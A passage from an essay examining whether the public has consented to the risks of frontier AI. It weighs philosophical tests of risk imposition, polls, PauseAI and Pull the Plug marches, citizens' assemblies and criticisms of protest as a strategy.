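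Robert Nozick was one of philosophy's strongest defenders of individual rights, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he struggled with how rights apply to risk. If killing someone violates their rights, it is unclear whether exposing them to a tiny chance of death does too, and Nozick found no obvious place for a theory of rights to draw the line. He considered a threshold of probability that gets lower as the harm gets worse. He also considered letting people impose some risks if they compensated those they harmed. Extinction would have the lowest threshold, and it would leave nobody to compensate.

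Sven Ove Hansson offers a more usable test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He presumes that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but this right is overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage. Driving roughly passes this test, because pedestrians also depend on ambulances and deliveries, and many of them drive.

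It is doubtful that frontier AI passes Hansson's test. A farmer in Kenya has as much to lose from extinction as a shareholder in an AI company, and would receive far less of the profit. New medicines might reach her too, but she has no way to make anyone provide them. PauseAI could drop the claim that every risk needs everyone's consent and still object to this one under either Nozick's threshold or Hansson's test.

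### The people a pause would harm

A pause would also harm people who did not agree to it. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some people who would otherwise have lived will die during the delay. Meindertsma defends a pause as reversible, but those deaths would not be.

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that developing superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He considers only the interests of people alive now, and finds that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". To see how this could follow, suppose someone has 40 years left without superintelligence and would have 400 if it went well. Developing it gives them more years on average as long as the chance of death is below 90 percent. Bostrom's models also account for factors such as the quality of the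 extra years.

But in surgery, the patient decides. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a "utilitarian social planner" choose the date. The commenter adds that ordinary people want things the calculation omits, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Haggstrom is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom wants to serve, and he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent". He writes in *Full speed ahead* that he is 58 and that the race puts his chance of reaching 65 in doubt.

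That is a better answer to Bostrom's analogy than to someone who is dying now and would take the risk. PauseAI's *AI Risks and Pause Counterarguments* responds to claims about AI's benefits by saying that AI could also be harmful, and that more time would help people learn to build it safely. It does not account for what people would lose by waiting. *An International Agreement* is more open about the drawbacks of a halt, which it says include lost benefits and costs to industry. It also accepts that a halt would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though it rates that risk as lower than on the present course.

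A defender of the pause might reasonably say that exposing people to death is worse than failing to save them. But a halt also stops people who are trying to build a cure, perhaps for patients who want it. Neither choice has everyone's agreement, so the lack of consent is not enough to show that stopping is right, though it is a good reason to put the decision to the public. To justify a halt in the meantime, PauseAI must also argue that after extinction nobody could decide anything, whereas the survivors of a delay could still change course.

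### Whether governments have already decided

Elected governments could have banned frontier AI and have not. On one view, this is the public's decision, made in the usual way through its representatives. PauseAI comes close to conceding this in its FAQ, where it writes that building such systems "requires all of us to allow these companies to gamble with our future". If people are allowing it, they have some part in the decision.

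Da Rui and Fournes answer that the public and its representatives cannot influence events if they do not know that a race is on. A legislature that has never considered a question has not decided it. But the same post also lists signs that leaders have begun to notice, including an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV on AI and human dignity, so this defence gets weaker every year. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives an explanation that does not depend on ignorance, which is that countries and companies keep going because each wants to be first. A government that carries on only because it fears its rivals has still made a choice, but that choice does not show what its citizens would prefer if everyone could stop together.

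A better answer is that American voters can accept a risk for themselves but not for Brazilians or Indians, who have no vote in American elections. This matters because, as PauseAI notes in its proposal, virtually all the leading AI companies are in the United States. This argument supports PauseAI's wish for a treaty that every UN member state signs. But even that treaty would not quite amount to the world's consent, because many of those states do not hold free elections.

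### Whether an uninformed public can agree to anything

Doctors ask for informed consent, but critics say the public does not understand AI. If the critics are right, the public's agreement would count for little, and perhaps its refusal would too.

In medicine, though, a patient who does not understand an operation cannot validly agree to it, so the surgeon usually waits. By the same reasoning, the public's ignorance would be a reason not to go ahead. The main exception is an emergency, when doctors may treat someone who is unconscious. Bostrom's fatal condition sounds like an emergency, but the public can still be asked for consent.

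A patient can give informed consent without a medical degree. She needs to know roughly what the operation is for, how likely it is to kill her and what else she could do. Samuel argues similarly that voters should not dictate the details of AI policy but can say whether some kinds of AI should exist at all. A surgeon can usually quote the odds from past operations, but the public would have to choose between experts who put the risk from AI near zero and experts who put it near certainty, and no explanation will reduce those estimates to one number. People can still decide how cautious to be given that disagreement.

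Da Rui and Fournes write that AI research would shut down tomorrow if everyone believed what the leaders of frontier AI believe. But those leaders have carried on despite their beliefs, so the beliefs alone are evidently not enough to make a person want to stop. The leaders may differ from the public because they have more to gain or because, as Meindertsma suspects, they trust themselves more than their rivals.

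## Polls, marches and who speaks for the public

Campaigners who say that nobody agreed to the risk can cite polls in which most people seem to refuse it. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, found that 63 percent of Americans supported preventing superintelligence. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64 percent said that developers should not build superhuman AI until they can prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Both organisations were hoping for that answer, and wording can change such results a great deal, but two different questions produced nearly the same majority.

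Greenberg pointed out to Meindertsma in 2024 that voters rarely think about AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, also found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on human relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Seismic would presumably have preferred the opposite result, so the finding is hard to dismiss.

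These findings are compatible. Most people worry more about their rent than about nuclear war, but would still vote against a nuclear war. A politician, though, has to care about how highly voters rank an issue as well as what the majority wants. Suppose 63 of every 100 voters want to prevent superintelligence, but 60 of those 63 choose their candidate on prices, jobs or immigration. A politician who ignores superintelligence then risks three votes, and may gain more than three by welcoming a data centre.

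### Why a poll is not a decision

People can tell pollsters that they want to prevent superintelligence and that they want AI to cure cancer, without giving anything up or having to reconcile the two. A parliament that passed a ban would have to reconcile them, and voters could punish it for choosing badly.

Short questions also leave out what other countries would do. A respondent might support a worldwide ban but not want the United States to stop while China carried on. PauseAI asks only for the worldwide version, so someone who says yes to a vaguer question may not support its treaty. The 64 percent also includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe and people who never would, and the two groups would disagree as soon as somebody claimed to have made it safe.

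The polls are better evidence for a more modest claim, that the public hasn't consented to the AI race, at least in the United States. Some people argue that the public consented by using chatbots or by electing governments that allow the race, but this is hard to argue when most people say no to it. The polls don't settle what governments should do next.

### Three hundred people, then perhaps a thousand

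Joining a march takes more effort than answering a poll. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI's British chapter and several other groups marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. They wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to support a pause publicly, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300 and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* also estimated 300 at the peak, while the co-organiser, Pull the Plug, counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. These figures could all be right, since people come and go during a march.

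It is unclear how many of the marchers wanted the halt PauseAI calls for. Those Transformer met included picture-book illustrators, one of whom had made a flag calling AI "the thief of everything", and a musician who wanted a licensing scheme for legitimate uses instead of a ban. Many brought up data centres and water. Another marcher, who had a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic but still worried about extinction. Maxime Fournes told the crowd "We do not agree on everything", but said they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. He was probably right, but slowing down is a much weaker demand than an international ban on training.

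PauseAI organised the march of 21 November, from the BBC to Downing Street, so its turnout is better evidence of the movement's support. The number is uncertain. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives around 1,000, but the article is about another march two weeks later, and the figure may have come from the organisers, who called the rally their largest. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports only "hundreds". Even several hundred would be many more than the few dozen who came to a PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025.

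London has about nine million people, so a crowd of 1,000 is about one in 9,000 of them. Turnout can show that some people care enough to spend a Saturday marching, and whether there are more of them than last time. It can't show what other Londoners think, or even that they disagree, because most people who support a cause never march for it.

PauseAI's recruitment shows the gap between agreeing and turning up. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days in September. If that means at least 20,000, then even if all 1,000 marchers in November were new recruits, at most one recruit in twenty came. The United States has a similar problem. The forum post *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* put the number of people committed to a march on Washington, named after the book *If Anyone Builds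 It, Everyone Dies*, at a little over 1,000.

Foot's article also explains the surge, which followed news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of extinction by the end of the decade. Protesters had been saying much the same outside DeepMind since 2023 without causing a surge. The marches don't seem to have caused people's worry, though they may have given worried people somewhere to go.

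### Letting a jury decide

Pull the Plug proposes a different way to find out what the public wants. According to Transformer, the group was started in Britain at the end of 2025 by Frieda Lurken, who also helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. Its main concern is the harm AI already does. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* calls on the government to fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions.

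A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. The organisers usually invite people at random, then pick from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, ethnicity and income. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, cites a count of 320 citizens' assemblies and juries around the world since 1986.

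An assembly on frontier AI would answer the expertise objection more directly than a march can. A maths teacher taking part could question both a scientist who expects disaster and one who thinks the idea absurd, and would have days to think about their answers. But somebody has to choose the scientists. Experts' estimates of the chance of disaster run from near zero to near certainty, so an organiser could tilt the result by inviting three from one end and one from the other. The dispute about who counts as an expert would continue in the committee that chooses the witnesses.

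In November 2025, 40 citizens met in French-speaking Switzerland for an assembly on AI and produced 20 proposals. The project also surveyed 734 residents, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, worked with the University of Geneva and Demoscan. The exercise shows that lay people can develop specific proposals on a subject as large as AI. However, its starting question was what role people want AI to play in society, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. That question is much broader than whether to accept a risk of extinction, and people can answer it without choosing between a halt and the benefits of carrying on.

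Pull the Plug's word "binding" is more of a problem than the idea of an assembly. If the public were evenly split on a ban, a random assembly of 40 people would still vote for it by 24 to 16 or more about 13 percent of the time, and against it by the same margin just as often. That hardly matters if the vote is only advice, but it matters a great deal if the vote is law and voters cannot remove the assembly's members. But governments can ignore advice. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' convention on climate "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others.

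PauseAI has its own reason to be careful about binding assemblies, because one might vote to continue frontier AI research. The February coalition asked the government both to back a global pause on that research and to carry out whatever binding assemblies decided, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). Those demands are consistent only if the assemblies agree with PauseAI. If they didn't, PauseAI, having argued that the public must consent, would have to accept the risk or explain why this public should not decide. It could reply that a British assembly cannot accept a risk on behalf of Kenya, but the same objection would apply to a British vote for a halt.

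Academics have taken up a milder version of the idea. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends a permanent assembly to advise on AI and society. Evidence of popular demand is weaker. A petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, cited Hinton's warning of a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction within 30 years. It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament.

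Both London groups have also used the word "assembly" loosely. PauseAI's press release describes the discussion after the February march as a "citizens' assembly-style gathering", and Pull the Plug planned to follow its own march on 5 December with a "People's Assembly" to discuss the results of what it called Britain's first major citizens' assembly on AI. Anyone could walk in to such a meeting, and most of those who did would have just marched, whereas members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot to avoid this kind of self-selection.

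### Experts brief, citizens write letters

In their fundraising post of mid-2026, PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes describe their supporters as a constituency, an organised group of voters that politicians can see, count and expect to remember an issue at elections. They do not claim that these supporters are a sample of the public. Scientists such as Hinton and Bengio supply the warning, while policy groups such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute brief politicians and draft proposals. PauseAI's role is to make it politically safe for politicians to act on what these scientists and groups tell them.

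The post illustrates this with an imaginary member of the European Parliament. She hears an excellent briefing and believes it, but does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with a growing industry and none of her voters has ever mentioned the subject. If voters had been writing to her for six months, the same briefing would lead her to act. The authors say they saw this happen at a conference they held at the European Parliament in February, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with their position but asked for more public support.

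Bricmont's remark fits the theory, but it comes from one conversation, as reported by PauseAI. "Bring me more voters" is also a polite way to turn down a campaigner. Da Rui and Fournes themselves mention that governments restricted human cloning without a strong constituency pushing them to, which is awkward for the theory. They reply that companies and states have far more to gain from AI than from cloning, so someone has to push back. They seem right about the incentives, but that doesn't show that a few thousand letter-writers could outweigh them.

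This division of labour answers much of the expertise objection. A freelance writer's letter need not explain how a neural network works, because it is meant to show that she cares. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought politicians take a movement seriously when it displays worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. In their view, even a clumsy letter counts, because the sender made the effort to find out whom to write to and what to say. They also mention tools that let a supporter register concern in a minute. These will raise the numbers, but such quick messages are weaker evidence of commitment, and legislators' staff can presumably tell which ones took little effort.

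The theory also changes what PauseAI can say about consent, because a constituency consists of the people who care most about an issue. Farmers in many countries have won subsidies that most voters would never have asked for, because the farmers remember the issue at elections and everyone else forgets it. PauseAI could win its treaty in the same way, but that would show only that organised minorities get results, which is also true of the AI industry. It wouldn't show that the public had consented. The polls help PauseAI's case, since they suggest that the majority prefers what this minority is campaigning for.

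### Whether protest does more harm than good

Some of PauseAI's sharpest critics share its fear of extinction but have objected that protesters copy the climate movement without the scientific consensus behind it. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, claimed in the February press release that there is a consensus that superintelligent systems "could have catastrophic consequences". He may be right about a claim that weak, since the typical AI researcher in the surveys gives catastrophe a real probability. But the same release quotes Stuart Russell's remark that most experts put the chance of extinction from superintelligence between 10 and 50 percent, and the medians in the 2023 survey were 5 and 10 percent, depending on the question. The Philadelphia Inquirer, by contrast, reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. A researcher could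 hold that view and still answer 5 percent, since the survey answer doesn't imply that the danger is imminent.

Climate protesters can point to a century of temperature records, but nothing comparable exists for superintelligence. One PauseAI supporter answers that most people don't need to understand the greenhouse effect in detail, and that with AI they need only the basic idea that creating something smarter than yourself is dangerous. That idea is easy to grasp, but the critics were complaining about a lack of evidence. Meindertsma gave a better reply in 2023, arguing that disagreement among experts about a fatal risk is a reason to wait.

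Other critics think that informed insiders settle complex technical questions better than crowds do. They point to the environmental movement, which had good science but still spent decades fighting nuclear power, a low-carbon source of electricity. They also say that nuclear strategy owed more to sober analysts at think tanks such as RAND than to marchers. Supporters of PauseAI reply that experts made thoughtful arguments about pandemics for years before Covid, but governments still failed to prepare.

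Over the past decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the danger of AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, and the money put concerned people into AI companies, think tanks and the American government. PauseAI has spent under $600,000 since 2023, at least 300 times less. Neither approach has produced a treaty. Working through insiders has achieved far more, but PauseAI has spent too little for its results to be much of a test of protest.

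Critics in AI safety think chants that OpenAI "sucks" and that Hassabis is "reckless" make the cause look juvenile to people who know nothing else about it. One compared the protesters to amateur footballers who wander on to the pitch during a professional match, so that their own side has to guard against them. Joint protests make this worse because nobody controls what the allies say. Before the February march, Miller wrote that most people in AI safety like broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they meet the actual partners. In *thoughts on the pause ai protest* (2026), a first-time marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone describes mixed feelings about the day and calls some other concerns about AI, such as its water use, "dumb".

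One PauseAI supporter replies that anyone who will only march beside reasonable, well-informed people who agree with them is choosing small protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does, "can only rally so many people". Campaigners also have reason to lead with something other than extinction. Transformer reported that Social Change Lab found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, which discusses a Social Change Lab randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, also advises against opening with extinction.

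Following that advice risks building a large movement that ends up wanting something else. PauseAI's supporters think its name guards against this because it states the policy, which makes the policy hard to distort. Da Rui and Fournes add a charter that binds every national chapter, and a brand licence that the central organisation can withdraw. These measures protect the demand for a halt, but they cannot ensure that everyone who joins wants it for the same reason. If researchers ever find a way to build superintelligence safely, PauseAI would have to tell its supporters that the pause can end, and an illustrator who marched because AI took her work would have no reason to agree.

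There is little evidence on whether protesters damage the experts' standing, but what exists is mildly reassuring. About 60 British policymakers signed an open letter to Hassabis from PauseAI's UK chapter, so at least those politicians did not find the association embarrassing. The industry's allies do use the movement's image against it. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed "doomers" for the firebomb attack on Altman's home. But "doomer" is a label for scientists and think tanks as much as for protesters, and Sacks would probably use it even if nobody marched. A proper test would show footage of a protest to one group and nothing to another, then ask both how far they trust Hinton.
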